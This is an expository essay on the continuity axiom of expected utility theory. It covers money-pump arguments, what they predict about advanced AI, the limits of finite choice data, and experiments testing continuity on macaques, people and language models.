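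- After heads, the agent would take the $90, which is worth 110 to it, over the 95% chance, which is worth 95.
- Refusing to pay therefore amounts to choosing a coin toss between $90 and nothing, which is worth 45 before the toss.
- Paying leaves the agent with a 47.5% chance of $100, minus a dollar, which is worth 46.5.

The agent pays the dollar, though it could have kept the same ticket for free by refusing both offers. It ends up a dollar poorer than if it had refused, however the coin lands and whether or not the ticket wins. This is a version of Gustafsson's money pump for independence, and it doesn't depend on the agent violating continuity. If the bonus grew gradually as the outcome approached certainty, the agent would satisfy continuity and still pay the dollar.

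Agents that treat tiny probabilities as zero violate both continuity and independence. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that traders can exploit these violations, and bases the argument against such discounting on the money pump for independence.

### How often the second concern matters

A lexicographic agent avoids guaranteed losses, but its lower-ranked concerns hardly ever affect its choices. Suppose an investor ranks avoiding ruin above making money. One investment pays $20, and another pays $1,000 but carries an additional one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin. The investor takes the $20 based on the risk of ruin alone, and would do the same if the second investment paid $1 billion.

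If no two options ever carried exactly the same risk of ruin, the investor would always choose the one with the lowest risk, and its preference for more money would never affect its choices. An expected-utility maximiser that gave ruin a utility of −1 and every other outcome a utility of 0 would make the same choices. That agent satisfies continuity and doesn't care about money.

An agent that does care about money can also come very close to the investor's behaviour. Suppose it counts ruin as a loss of 10¹⁵ dollars. An extra 10⁻¹² chance of ruin then costs it $1,000, more than the $980 it would gain from the second investment, so like the investor, it takes the $20. A reply in the discussion below *Money pumping* argues more generally that a continuous theory can usually approximate a discontinuous one as closely as one likes, and that the two look the same in virtually all circumstances.

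The investor's second concern, money, does affect its choice when the options carry exactly the same risk of ruin. Such ties are rare in ordinary life but easy to arrange in a game, a simulation or a written question. If both options are described as carrying no risk of ruin, the investor takes the one with more money. Ties also occur when both options depend on the same risky event, or when the investor can no longer affect whether ruin happens. An agent that cares only about ruin would be indifferent in all these cases.

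A designer who wanted the second concern to matter more often might let the agent treat very small differences in risk as ties. This can make it exploitable. Suppose an agent ignores differences in the risk of ruin below one in a million, and chooses between these three gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of ruin | Average payout |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | $20 |
| Y | 0.6 in a million | $21 |
| Z | 1.2 in a million | $22 |

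The agent prefers Y to X and Z to Y, because in each case the payout is higher and the difference in risk is too small to count. But the difference in risk between X and Z is large enough to count, so it prefers X to Z. Its preferences form a cycle, like the job candidate's, and a trader could charge it for every swap.

Rounding each gamble's risk to the nearest millionth before comparing them removes the circle but violates independence, because a coin toss can halve a risk that is just large enough to count and make it too small to count. Ignoring tiny probabilities violates independence in much the same way. The lexicographic ranking therefore resists exploitation only if the agent applies it exactly, and applying it exactly means that the second concern rarely affects a choice.

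### Is continuity a harmless assumption?

Some people regard the axiom as a mathematical convenience because violations are so hard to see in practice. *Money pumping* describes it as "a technical assumption", and a commenter on the post calls it unimportant because it only rules out preferences with a tie-breaker. For agents that satisfy the other axioms, Hausner's theorem supports the commenter's description of what the axiom rules out.

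Some apparent objections to continuity are also really objections to something else. Another reader in that discussion, who finds the axiom an obstacle, describes a value function on which a mixture of A and B can be better than either. The reply is that such a function violates independence, because if B is better than A, a gamble that always gives B shouldn't improve when it sometimes gives A instead. Giving up continuity therefore wouldn't help this reader.

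But the axiom isn't harmless, because tie-breakers can include things that matter a great deal. For the investor, everything except ruin is a tie-breaker, including any amount of money. Continuity settles whether an agent will accept some additional risk of ruin for any gain, and disagreement about that is a disagreement about values rather than mathematics.

The comparison with a single scale also assumes an enormous penalty for ruin. If the penalty is the $10 million that economists might infer from workers' wages, a 10⁻¹² risk of death costs a thousandth of a cent, so the agent takes the $1,000 investment. Even an agent that counts ruin as a loss of 10¹⁵ dollars takes it if the extra risk falls to 10⁻¹⁶, which costs it only 10 cents. The lexicographic investor refuses both times. Its behaviour resembles that of an extreme expected-utility maximiser and differs greatly from that of the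 moderate ones used in most applications of the theory. The assumption is harmless only where the risks are never small enough, or the gains never large enough, for this difference to show.

### What the argument predicts about advanced AI

Some writers on AI have used money pumps to predict how very capable systems will behave. Bales (2023) sets out the argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*. An agent that violates any of the four axioms is open to a series of trades that ends in a certain loss. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, and a competent system won't accept such trades. Advanced AI will therefore satisfy the axioms and behave as if it maximised expected utility.

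Bales rejects this argument. It fails most clearly for continuity, because nobody has shown that violating continuity leads to a guaranteed loss. In his version of the investor's trade, an agent pays one penny to avoid a 10% risk of a bad outcome, and the same amount to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk and so on. He calls this "quasi-exploitation".

Earlier in 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued more generally that no theorem shows that advanced agents that violate the axioms must choose strategies that are worse by their own standards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, links the axioms to expected utility, not to losses. Money-pump arguments do concern losses, but they rest on further premises that advanced AI might not satisfy. Thornley mainly criticizes the money-pump argument for completeness.

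If Thornley is right about completeness, the case for continuity is even weaker, because Gustafsson's argument for continuity assumes the other three axioms. For example, the agent that judges gambles by both wealth and safety violates the Archimedean version only because it can't compare some gambles, and a trader can't count on it to pay to swap one of those for another. Bales, however, suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model how an AI system behaves. This would restore one premise of the argument for continuity, but the agent's loss would still be uncertain.

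One could repair the prediction by claiming that advanced AI will avoid quasi-exploitation as well, but Bales is sceptical of that claim. He imagines a system designed to promote wellbeing, which counts suffering as bad in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and so accept a fixed loss to avoid any chance of it. Nothing about this system suggests that its designers failed to make it competent.

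A lexicographic agent might not be easy to cheat, either. A stranger could offer it infinite value in return for £100, but he may be lying, and almost any other use of the money might offer a better chance of infinite value. Similarly, the ruin-averse investor shouldn't spend a dollar on removing a one-in-a-trillion risk if the dollar would buy more safety elsewhere. The schemes in which a lexicographic agent pays for tiny changes in probability assume that it has no better use for the money.

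Bales also considers leaving continuity out of the prediction, since mathematicians have models of agents that satisfy only the other axioms. He worries that such a model might allow so much behaviour that it would be little help in predicting what an AI system will do. But he argues that the full set of axioms has a similar problem, because one can model any behaviour as maximising expected utility. If so, continuity adds little predictive power unless one also knows something about the system's goals.

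He thinks the option worth taking seriously is to keep continuity while remembering that it is a simplifying assumption. This is a more careful version of the view that the assumption is harmless. It works much better for predicting everyday trade-offs than for predicting whether a system would accept a tiny risk of catastrophe, because the answer to the latter depends on the assumption.

Even the risk of a guaranteed loss might not put much pressure on AI systems to satisfy the axioms. Bales points out that avoiding a purely hypothetical exploiter brings no benefit. A real one would have to know the system's preferences and be able to supply the trades, and could often cheat the system more easily by lying to it. Making a system satisfy the axioms also takes effort that could go into improving it in other ways. The pressure to satisfy continuity should be weaker still, since violating continuity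 alone doesn't lead to a guaranteed loss.

A system that violates continuity also might not want to correct this in the systems it helps to build. Bales argues this for an AI system with circular preferences, since a successor without them would sometimes pay for things that the original system considers worse. By the same reasoning, a ruin-averse system that trained a successor to treat ruin as only finitely bad would expect the successor to accept risks that it would itself refuse whatever the possible gain.

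## What can a finite set of choices show about continuity?

The threat of exploitation gives little reason to expect an agent to satisfy the continuity axiom, so finding out whether it does requires observing its choices. But any experiment includes only finitely many choices, and the axiom concerns every probability between 0 and 1.

### Why no list of choices refutes the axiom

An experimenter can refute transitivity with three choices, if an agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Two choices can refute independence, as they did for many of Osborne and Rubinstein's students. But if L ≻ M ≻ N, continuity requires only that some mixture of L and N be exactly as good as M. An agent that has chosen M over the mixture at a hundred different probabilities might still be indifferent at one that nobody tried. Andrews therefore writes that continuity conditions "have no content for finite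 collections of options".

Lim and Strzalecki (2026), in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data*, study exactly what a finite list of choices can rule out. They start from a theorem that Peter Fishburn published in 1975. For each choice, subtract the probabilities of the rejected gamble from those of the chosen one, outcome by outcome. The choices fit expected utility theory unless some weighted average of the resulting rows is zero for every outcome. The students who switched between the two questions produce these rows:

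| Choice | Nothing | $3,000 | $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of $4,000 over 25% chance of $3,000 | +0.05 | −0.25 | +0.20 |
| Sure $3,000 over 80% chance of $4,000 | −0.20 | +1.00 | −0.80 |

Four times the top row plus the bottom row is zero in every column. An expected-utility maximiser could not have made both choices, because multiplying each row's entries by the utilities of the outcomes and adding the results would have to give a positive number, and four times one positive number plus another can't be zero.

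The ruin-averse investor violates continuity but none of the other axioms. Suppose it refuses gambles that lead to ruin with some probability r and otherwise pay $30, and takes a sure $20 instead. Each refusal gives a row with +1 for $20, −(1−r) for $30 and −r for ruin. The investor also prefers a sure $30 to a sure $20, which gives a row with −1 for $20, +1 for $30 and 0 for ruin. No row has a positive entry for ruin, so a weighted average of the rows can be zero only if the refusals get no weight. That leaves only the row for preferring $30 to $20, which isn't zero. The investor's choices therefore fit expected utility theory, however many gambles it has refused and however small the risks were.

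As r shrinks toward zero, the row for the refusal approaches +1, −1 and 0, the exact opposite of the row for the sure sums. An infinite series of refusals at ever smaller r would therefore contradict expected utility theory, but no finite series does.

In a finite experiment, an agent that refuses every risk of ruin makes the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser with a large enough finite penalty for ruin. If the smallest risk in the experiment was one in a million, a penalty of $10 million is enough. The conditions that Lim and Strzalecki propose for finite data are all strengthened forms of independence, and none corresponds to continuity.

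Confirming the axiom is easier, at least for three given options. If an agent picks one mixture of L and N over M, and picks M over another mixture of L and N, it has shown that the Archimedean version holds for L, M and N. Exact indifference is harder to confirm, since an agent that has to pick one of two options can't show that it is indifferent. Lim and Strzalecki count each choice as a strict preference, because if a choice meant only "at least as good", any data would fit an agent that is indifferent between all options. The axiom also covers every triple of gambles, so confirming it for a few triples doesn't confirm it for the rest.

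### What a finer grid can tell apart

The table compares three agents that each choose between a sure $90 and a gamble that pays either $100 or nothing. The first is the agent discussed earlier, which adds $20 to the value of any certain outcome and therefore has no indifference probability for $100, $90 and $0. The other two are expected-utility maximisers, whose indifference probabilities for the same sums are 97% and 99.99%.

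| Chance of $100 | Certainty bonus | Indifferent at 97% | Indifferent at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $90 | $90 | $90 |
| 96.9% | $90 | $90 | $90 |
| 97.1% | $90 | gamble | $90 |
| 99.9% | $90 | gamble | $90 |
| 100% | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An experimenter who raises the chance in steps of 5% can't tell the three agents apart, because they all switch between 95% and 100%. Steps of 0.1% distinguish the agent that is indifferent at 97%, but the other two still make identical choices. Steps of 0.001% would separate those two, but wouldn't separate the certainty-bonus agent from one that is indifferent at 99.9999%. Any finite grid leaves a gap between its last step below 100% and 100% itself, and an indifference probability could lie in that gap.

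Questions that test independence would show that the certainty-bonus agent doesn't maximise expected utility, but not that it violates continuity, since its bonus might grow gradually within that gap.

A finer grid is still worth having, because it raises the price of explaining the choices by expected utility. If an expected-utility maximiser prefers M to a gamble that gives N with probability g and L otherwise, then

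(u(M) − u(N)) / (u(L) − u(M)) > (1 − g) / g

If the agent refuses a 5% risk of N, the drop in utility from M to N must be more than 19 times the gain from M to L. If it refuses a 0.1% risk, the drop must be more than 999 times the gain. This is believable if N is death, but very hard to believe for the three sums of money, because losing $90 would have to be more than 999 times as bad as gaining $10 is good. Such a refusal doesn't refute continuity, but anyone who defends continuity must attribute a bizarre utility function to the agent.

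This kind of evidence accumulates only if the same outcomes recur. Some experimenters draw their gambles at random, so as not to favour any theory. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if the sums of money come from a continuous range, the choices will fit expected utility theory with probability 1, whatever people choose. Suppose one question offers a sure $41.27 or a gamble between $70.55 and $3.10, and the next offers five different sums. No sum appears twice, so one can always find utilities that fit the recorded choices. In practice experimenters round the sums, which makes violations possible but very unlikely. The choices13k dataset, the largest collection of choices between pairs of gambles, follows this method, and Lim and Strzalecki found no violation by any of the 4,741 people in it who had answered at least two questions. When they also required that utility increase with money, 414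 of the 2,035 people whose questions made a violation possible violated the theory.

### Switches, smooth curves and indifference

Tests of continuity usually look for one of these properties and report it as if it were another:

- Single switch: as the chance of L rises from 0 to 1, the agent's usual choice changes from M to the mixture once and never changes back.
- Smooth frequencies: if the agent faces each choice many times, the share of times it picks the mixture changes gradually with the chance of L.
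- Indifference probability: at some chance of L strictly between 0 and 1, the mixture is exactly as good as M.

Only the last of these is the continuity axiom. An agent can have any one of them without having all the others:

| Agent | Single switch | Smooth frequencies | Indifference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact expected-utility maximiser | yes | no | yes |
| Agent that rounds probabilities | yes | no | no |
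| Agent that likes even odds | no | no | yes |
| Certainty bonus, with errors | yes | yes, below 100% | no |

An exact expected-utility maximiser with an indifference probability of 60% never picks the mixture at 59.9% and always picks it at 60.1%, so its choice frequency jumps from 0 to 100% even though it satisfies the axiom. The frequency changes gradually only if the agent makes errors or its tastes vary.

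Suppose another agent rounds every probability to the nearest percent before calculating. On a scale where $10 has utility 0 and $30 has utility 1, its utility for $20 is 0.595. The gamble on $30 is worth at most 0.59 to this agent until the chance of winning reaches 59.5%, and at least 0.60 from then on. The agent switches from $20 to the gamble once, well inside the range, but is never indifferent between them. Any agent that handles probabilities with limited precision may violate the exact-indifference version this way, which is very different from fearing ruin above everything.

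The agent that likes even odds values a gamble at its average payout plus a thrill, which is worth $5 at 50-50 and shrinks steadily to nothing at 40% and 60%. Suppose it can have a sure $23 or a gamble that pays either $30 or $10. It is indifferent when the chance of $30 is about 47%, about 57% or 65%. It takes the gamble between 47% and 57%, the $23 between 57% and 65%, and the gamble again above 65%. This agent violates independence, but a test that treats several indifference probabilities as a failure of continuity would misclassify it, since the axiom requires only that there be at least one.

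Errors can make a violation of continuity look smooth. Suppose that the certainty-bonus agent sometimes picks the option it values less, and does so more often when the two values are close:

share of mixtures chosen = 1 / (1 + exp(−(value of mixture − value of M) / 10))

It then picks the gamble on $100 over the sure $90 about 12% of the time when the chance of winning is 90%, and 25% of the time when the chance is 99%. The share approaches 27% as the chance approaches certainty, then jumps to 73% when the $100 is sure. Below 100%, the share changes smoothly and never reaches 50%. But an experimenter who tests only 90% and 100%, and fits the usual S-shaped curve to the two shares, will estimate that the share crosses 50% when the chance is about 97%.

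DRMacIver's *What might a continuous rational agent look like?* describes an agent that compares the expected utilities of two options with increasing precision, but may give up at any stage and toss a coin. The closer the options are in expected utility, the more often it tosses. Its choice frequencies vary smoothly and pass through 50% exactly where the expected utilities are equal, so this agent has smooth frequencies and also satisfies the continuity axiom. But its frequencies violate independence. If both options are mixed with a large share of the same third gamble, they become nearly equal in value, and the agent's choices approach a coin toss. Lim and Strzalecki warn that errors can therefore produce false violations of independence. In tests of continuity, the danger is often that errors hide a real violation.

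Suppose a ruin-averse investor sometimes overlooks small risks. It overlooks a 1% risk of ruin 9% of the time, a 0.1% risk half the time and a 0.01% risk 91% of the time. It refuses the gamble whenever it notices the risk and accepts it otherwise. Its choice frequency therefore passes smoothly through 50% when the risk is 0.1%, which suggests an indifference probability of 99.9%. That conclusion is right if a preference is just a disposition to choose. But if a preference is a judgement that explains the choice, the investor has no indifference probability, and the 99.9% reflects only how often it notices risks of different sizes.

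### Fitted curves assume what they seem to show

Researchers often don't look for the switch at all. They assume that the agent assigns a utility to each outcome, add a rule for errors, and let a computer find the utilities that best match the choices. This procedure presupposes continuity. Once L, M and N have ordinary numbers as utilities, the indifference probability is

α = (u(M) − u(N)) / (u(L) − u(N))

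which always lies strictly between 0 and 1 if L ≻ M ≻ N. The computer will produce such a number even for the ruin-averse investor. Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues, in *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*, acknowledge this. One could still fit a utility function to the choices of an animal that violated the axiom, they write, but the function wouldn't express how much the animal valued its options.

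Models that let people distort probabilities have the same problem. In these models, a gamble on L and N is worth w(α)u(L) + (1−w(α))u(N), where w is a weighting curve with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. If the curve has no jumps, it takes every value in between, including the one that makes the gamble exactly as good as M. The modeled agent must therefore satisfy continuity for these options, even if it badly violates independence.

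A smooth curve can also be so steep near certainty that its effect on choices looks like a jump. One version of a widely used formula is w(p) = exp(−√(−ln p)), which gives a 99% chance a weight of only about 90%. An agent that uses this curve and values money at face value is indifferent between a sure $90 and a 98.9% chance of $100. An experiment that varies probabilities in steps of 5% could not distinguish this agent from the one with the certainty bonus. To test for continuity rather than assume it, researchers need a model that allows the curve to jump at 0 and at 1, and an experiment with probabilities close enough to those ends to show whether it does.

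### Juice gambles for macaques

In 2021, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues published the most direct test of the axiom on animals. Four male rhesus macaques chose between pictures on a screen that stood for amounts of fruit juice, from 0 to 0.9 ml. For two of them, the height of a bar showed the amount and its width showed the probability. For the other two, a shaded circle showed the probability. Each animal made more than 10,000 choices in training, and received the juice or the result of the gamble it had chosen.

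The experimenters first tested the conditions that the axiom assumes. Each of the four monkeys chose the larger chance of the same reward in most trials. The monkeys' majority choices formed a consistent ranking in all 141 sets of three rewards that the experimenters checked for transitivity.

The test of continuity used three rewards, A, B and C, from best to worst. The monkey chose between B for certain and a gamble that gave A with some probability and C otherwise. The probability varied from 10% to 90%, in steps of 10 percentage points for two monkeys and 12.5 for the others, and the choices came up repeatedly in random order. To pass, a monkey had to do three things:

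1. pick B significantly more than half the time for at least one probability,
2. pick the gamble significantly more than half the time for at least one other probability, and
3. pick the gamble more often as the chance of A rose.

The first two conditions are the Archimedean version of the axiom, which the experimenters preferred for testing because it doesn't involve exact indifference. They then estimated the indifference probability by fitting an S-shaped curve to the choice frequencies and finding where it crossed 50%. They would have counted finding no such probability, or more than one, as a violation.

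All four monkeys passed for every set of rewards. As expected, they also demanded a higher chance of A when the experimenters increased the sure reward from 0.25 to 0.35 ml, and when they reduced A from 0.50 to 0.40 ml. Two of the monkeys went on to 14 tests with different sure rewards, 14 in which B was a gamble, and four in which the mixture had three possible outcomes. They had an indifference probability in every test.

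These results rule out some simple ways of violating the axiom. No monkey chose as if it looked at the amount first and used the probability only to break ties, which would have meant taking the gamble even when its chance of A was 10%. Nor did any monkey choose as if it looked at the probability first, which would have meant always taking the sure reward.

The experiment could have missed a subtler violation. A monkey that values a sure reward as if it contained an extra 0.02 ml of juice would violate continuity for rewards of 0.50, 0.49 and 0 ml. It would value the sure 0.49 ml at 0.51 ml, more than any gamble between 0.50 and 0 ml. If the sure reward were 0.25 ml instead, the monkey would be indifferent at a 54% chance of 0.50 ml, so its choices would show no violation. The violation appears only when the best and middle rewards are very close, and then only at probabilities above the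 highest one in the experiment. Leaving out those probabilities could also have led to a false finding of a violation, because a monkey with a real indifference probability of 97% would have failed the test.

Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues also looked for jumps by changing the size of the best reward in steps of 0.01 ml. The indifference probability changed gradually, and 24 of 25 average values fell within the range predicted by the curve through the other points. This is good evidence that the monkeys traded amounts against probabilities in an orderly way, but the continuity axiom doesn't restrict how choices respond to small changes in the amount of juice.

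They concede that no experiment could detect a violation in the strict mathematical sense, because that would take infinitely many tests. But they argue that animals can't perceive tiny differences in probability, so the biologically relevant test is one within the range of differences animals can notice. This is a fair answer to their question, which was whether it makes sense to search a monkey's brain for cells that encode utility, since how the monkey would choose at 99.99% doesn't matter for that purpose.

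Even within that range, the monkeys' preferences weren't stable enough for a much finer grid. Between the first and second halves of a session, the indifference probability fell by 2 or 3 percentage points in two monkeys and by 10 in the others, perhaps because they had drunk more juice by then. It also drifted over weeks and months.

The experimenters compared six formulas for the monkeys' behaviour. Five of them imply continuity, so a good fit by any of these is not evidence for it. The sixth can violate continuity because it adds a score for the amount to a score for the probability, so a large enough reward can be worth choosing at any probability above zero. It fitted worse than the other utility-based formulas. This is slight evidence for continuity, though adding two scores is only one of many ways to violate the axiom.

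The monkeys gambled only for sips of juice, and the worst outcome they faced was getting little or none. No one has proposed a gamble over juice as a counterexample to the continuity axiom.

### Captivity and a poisoned pill

In *The influence of fear in decisions*, Chanel and Chichilnisky (2009) reported an experiment that comes close to testing the axiom on people, although Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues wrote twelve years later that nobody had done so. Chanel and Chichilnisky asked 50 students to imagine being kidnapped and locked in a room with nothing to do and no way of contacting anyone. The outcomes were lengths of captivity, which put bearable and catastrophic outcomes on the same scale.

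The students first built a personal scale of badness. Each wrote down a length of time in the room, x₁, such that a 33% chance of x₁ with one month otherwise was as bad as a 33% chance of three months with two months otherwise. The same question with x₁ in place of three months gave x₂, and so on up to x₆. According to the usual theories, each step from one length to the next adds the same amount of badness. The students then gave indifference probabilities for gambles on this scale. Finally, they opened an envelope containing a new gamble, with some chance of 40 years, and otherwise three months. They stated the chance of 40 years at which this gamble was exactly as bad as x₃ for certain. x₃ ranged from 4.5 to 18 months across students.

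Eight students had given inconsistent answers earlier on, which left 42. If badness is proportional to time, somebody whose x₃ was 9 months should accept a chance of (9−3)/(480−3), or about 1.3%, of spending 480 months in the room. Chanel and Chichilnisky treated any answer within a factor of five of the predicted one as compatible with the student's earlier choices. The answers divided as follows:

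| Stated chance of 40 years | Students |
|---|---|
| Zero | 10 |
| Above zero, but far lower than predicted | 9 |
| Roughly as predicted | 17 |
| Far higher than predicted | 6 |

The ten answers of zero are the closest these experiments come to a report of a continuity violation. Read literally, the answer makes no sense, because a gamble with no chance of 40 years is just three months, which is better than x₃. The students probably meant that no risk of 40 years was small enough. That statement covers all probabilities at once, which no finite series of choices can do. But a person whose true answer was one in a billion might also have written zero. The questionnaire included a printed scale of risks down to 1 in 10 billion, which helped students name tiny numbers and so makes rounding less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

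Chanel and Chichilnisky also count the nine very low answers against expected utility theory, which is much less convincing. Those students complied with the axiom by naming a chance, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Their answers conflict with the prediction only because the prediction extends a scale of months to 40 years. If losing most of one's adult life is more than proportionally bad, an expected-utility maximiser would also give a very low answer.

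The experiment is meant to test monotone continuity, the version of the axiom about ever less likely events. But the students had to name a known probability for a single bad outcome, so their answers bear more directly on the versions about mixtures.

*Valuing life* (2011) reports answers to a simpler question about death. In 1998, Chanel and Chichilnisky asked 64 members of a research centre for quantitative economics to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them lethal. Anyone who swallowed a pill and survived would receive €152,450. Thirty-three refused. Economists usually calculate the value someone places on their life by dividing the payment by the risk of death, which implies that each person who refused valued their life at more than €152 trillion. That is about seven times the world's annual income at the time, whereas most studies estimate a few million dollars.

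The refusals don't show that anyone violates continuity. By the inequality above, an expected-utility maximiser refuses the pill if dying is more than about a billion times as bad as winning the money is good. Chanel and Chichilnisky concede in a footnote that expected utility theory could explain the refusals by assuming that some people are infinitely averse to risk, with a utility function that has no lower limit. They dislike this solution because it brings back the St Petersburg paradox. But the assumption isn't needed, because a large finite penalty for dying can explain a single refusal at a known risk while utility stays bounded.

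The 31 people who accepted tell us more about the axiom. They preferred a mixture of death and money to their present situation, and would presumably have refused if half the pills had been lethal. If we take their hypothetical answers at face value, the Archimedean version of the axiom holds for them with death as the worst outcome.

In 2009, 120 members of the centre, including 57 of the original group, were asked the same question. This time 77 refused the gamble. Fifteen of the 57 had changed their answer, twelve of them from yes to no, and nine of the fifteen had had children in the meantime. One person who switched to yes said they took far bigger risks every day for much smaller rewards. Becoming a parent plausibly makes one's own death worse, and a larger but still finite penalty is enough to turn a yes into a no, so the changes fit expected utility theory quite well. They also suggest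 that many people have no settled answer at such odds, even though 84% of the original group had studied or taught statistics at graduate level.

More recent work on human choice tends to leave continuity out. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, tested four other conditions, chosen partly because simple choices without mixtures can reveal violations. They let participants revise their choices, to separate mistakes from deliberate violations. For each condition, participants saw all of their own choices that could have violated it, whether or not any of them had. Someone who answers "zero" to Chanel and Chichilnisky's question could be given a similar chance to revise that answer by being offered one in a trillion.

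### Requirements for a better test

No experiment can refute the axiom outright, but one can settle a narrower claim, such as that an agent refuses a given gamble at every risk down to one in a million. The experiment needs outcomes that could plausibly produce a violation. The worst outcome could be death, ruin or decades of captivity, and the best could be something like immortality. The experiment should also include triples in which the best and middle outcomes are nearly equal, like $100 and $90, because a certainty bonus shows up only in those triples.

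With people and animals, experimenters have to use hypothetical questions to test extreme outcomes. They can use real money, but then the worst result is a small loss. Giving the same participants both kinds of test would at least show whether their hypothetical answers predict their real ones where both are possible.

The experimenter should concentrate the tested probabilities near 0 and 1. An evenly spaced grid that reached a one-in-a-billion risk would take a billion questions, whereas testing risks of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on would take nine. If the agent switches only once, the experimenter can also halve the remaining interval with each question and locate the switch to within one part in a billion after 30 questions. The experimenter also needs to ask some questions elsewhere in the range to check that there is only one switch.

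The agent has to understand very small probabilities, which are hard to learn from experience. An agent that plays a gamble 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing an outcome whose probability is 1 in 1,000. A picture doesn't help much either, because a bar drawn to scale for a one-in-a-million chance would be too thin to see. The experimenter therefore has to state the odds. The experimenter also has to check separately that the agent prefers a one-in-a-million risk to a one-in-a-thousand risk of the same disaster, because the choices of an agent that ignores the difference can't show anything about continuity at that scale.

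The experimenter must also repeat each choice many times, since a single refusal may be a mistake. With 20 repetitions, the agent can accept the gamble at most five times if the experimenter is to conclude, at the usual significance level, that it refuses more often than not. Distinguishing an agent that accepts 40% of the time from an indifferent one takes about 200 repetitions. The experimenter should vary the order and position of the options, and should compare early answers with late ones because the macaques' preferences shifted within a single session.

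Replacing the sure middle option with a slightly risky one would also help, because it would show whether the agent is attached to certainty or afraid of the worst outcome. The certainty-bonus agent values a 99% chance of $90 at $89.10, so it is indifferent between that and an 89.1% chance of $100. The ruin-averse investor still refuses any risk of ruin when its safe alternative becomes a gamble between $20 and $10.

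Before collecting data, the experimenter should state how close to 0 or 1 an indifference probability can be before the test fails to detect it. The results can then include the utility function that a defender of the axiom would have to attribute to the agent. For example, if an agent refuses a one-in-a-billion risk of ruin in 19 out of 20 trials, it is either violating continuity or treating ruin as about a billion times as bad as the gain is good.

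## What have tests on language models found?

Language models suit this kind of experiment well. They can answer the same question thousands of times, and some give the exact probability of each possible answer, so the experimenter needn't repeat the question. An axiom covers far more choices than a person could sit through. Andrews suggests that this breadth may even be an advantage with language models, because researchers can generate problems and collect answers cheaply.

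Researchers have mostly tested language models on choices involving modest sums of money and ordinary investments. In these experiments, models that reason before answering usually weigh money against probability in an orderly way, which fits the continuity axiom. The reported scores for continuity itself are much weaker evidence. Some agents that violate the axiom would get full marks, and an agent that satisfies it would often lose marks on one of the two continuity tests.

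### A single switch from $20 to a gamble

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues wrote a separate test for each of the four axioms. For continuity, they asked the model 21 questions, each a choice between $20 for certain and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10. The chance of $30 rose from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. In each question, they told the model to maximise its monetary gain and let it answer A, B or "Indifferent". A model got full marks if it switched once between the $20 and the gamble, and lost marks if it switched back and forth.

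"Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before answering, complied with the four axioms more often than models that answer immediately. This held across model families and sizes. The models included Meta's Llama 3.1 and some fairly small ones, such as the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. Tak and colleagues conclude that non-thinking models often fail even basic requirements of rationality.

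A single switch is a poor sign of continuity, though. The table shows how four agents would do on the 21 questions:

| Agent | Choices as the chance of $30 rises | Switches | Satisfies continuity for these sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises average payout | $20 below 50%, gamble above | 1 | yes |
| Adds $20 to the value of any certain outcome | $20 up to 95%, $30 at 100% | 1 | no |
| Ranks gambles by their best outcome | $20 at 0%, gamble from 5% | 1 | no |
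| Maximises average payout, with errors | mostly $20 below 50%, mostly the gamble above | often 3 or more | yes |

The agent with the certainty bonus values a sure $20 at 40, a 95% chance of $30 at 29, and a sure $30 at 50. It therefore switches once, between 95% and 100%, and gets full marks without ever being indifferent. The agent that looks only at the best outcome, which is one way to misread an instruction to maximise monetary gain, also gets full marks without ever being indifferent.

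The last agent has an indifference probability of 50% but makes mistakes. Suppose it picks the worse option 27% of the time when the average payouts differ by $1, 5% of the time when they differ by $3, and less than 1% of the time when they differ by $5 or more. Even with these modest error rates, it would answer all 21 questions with a single switch only about half the time.

Tak and colleagues avoided one source of such errors by always taking the model's most probable next word instead of sampling at random. A model can still make an arithmetic mistake at one probability and not at the next. The test may largely measure such mistakes, because the instruction turns each question into a calculation with a right answer: the gamble pays $19 on average at 45% and $21 at 55%. They included the instruction because the test requires a known ranking of the three amounts. Telling the model only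 that more money is better would have fixed the ranking without dictating its attitude to risk. Scoring the probability at which the model switches its choice would also have helped, since a switch at 50% is much better evidence for continuity than one between 95% and 100%.

### Choices without an instruction

In a separate experiment, Tak and colleagues left the instruction out. The model chose between a sure $10, $20, $50 or $100 and a gamble that paid either a larger prize or nothing. The chance of winning ranged from 30% to 70%, and the gamble's average payout ranged from 15% below the sure amount to 15% above it. With thinking switched on, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 almost always chose the option with the higher average payout.

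This is better evidence about continuity than the test designed for it. A model that chooses this way prefers a sure $100 to a 40% chance of $238, which pays about $95 on average, but prefers a 45% chance of $233, which pays about $105 on average, to the sure $100. If it also prefers more money to less, it would take a 45% chance of $238 over the sure $100. It would then rank one mixture of $238 and nothing below $100 and another above it, as the Archimedean version requires, and nobody told it where to switch.

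The same choices are evidence against a large certainty bonus, which would make the sure option more attractive at every probability. The agent with the $20 bonus refuses the 45% chance of $233. A taste for risk could offset the bonus, but it would have to do so across four sure amounts and eight probabilities. The choices don't rule out a bonus of a few cents.

Non-thinking models did much worse. Their willingness to gamble often barely changed with the average payout. An agent like that can fail a test of continuity without having any extreme preference, because it doesn't respond to the numbers. In another experiment, which compared known with unknown odds, a non-thinking version of Olmo3 mostly followed the order in which the options appeared, though it at first seemed neutral between the two.

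When Tak and colleagues used an emotional prompt that told Qwen3 to pretend to be afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. This looks more like a violation of continuity, but an ordinary risk-averse agent would behave the same way in this experiment. For example, an agent whose utility is the square root of its payout would refuse every gamble in the set, because it accepts a gamble that pays 15% more on average only if the chance of winning is at least about 87%.

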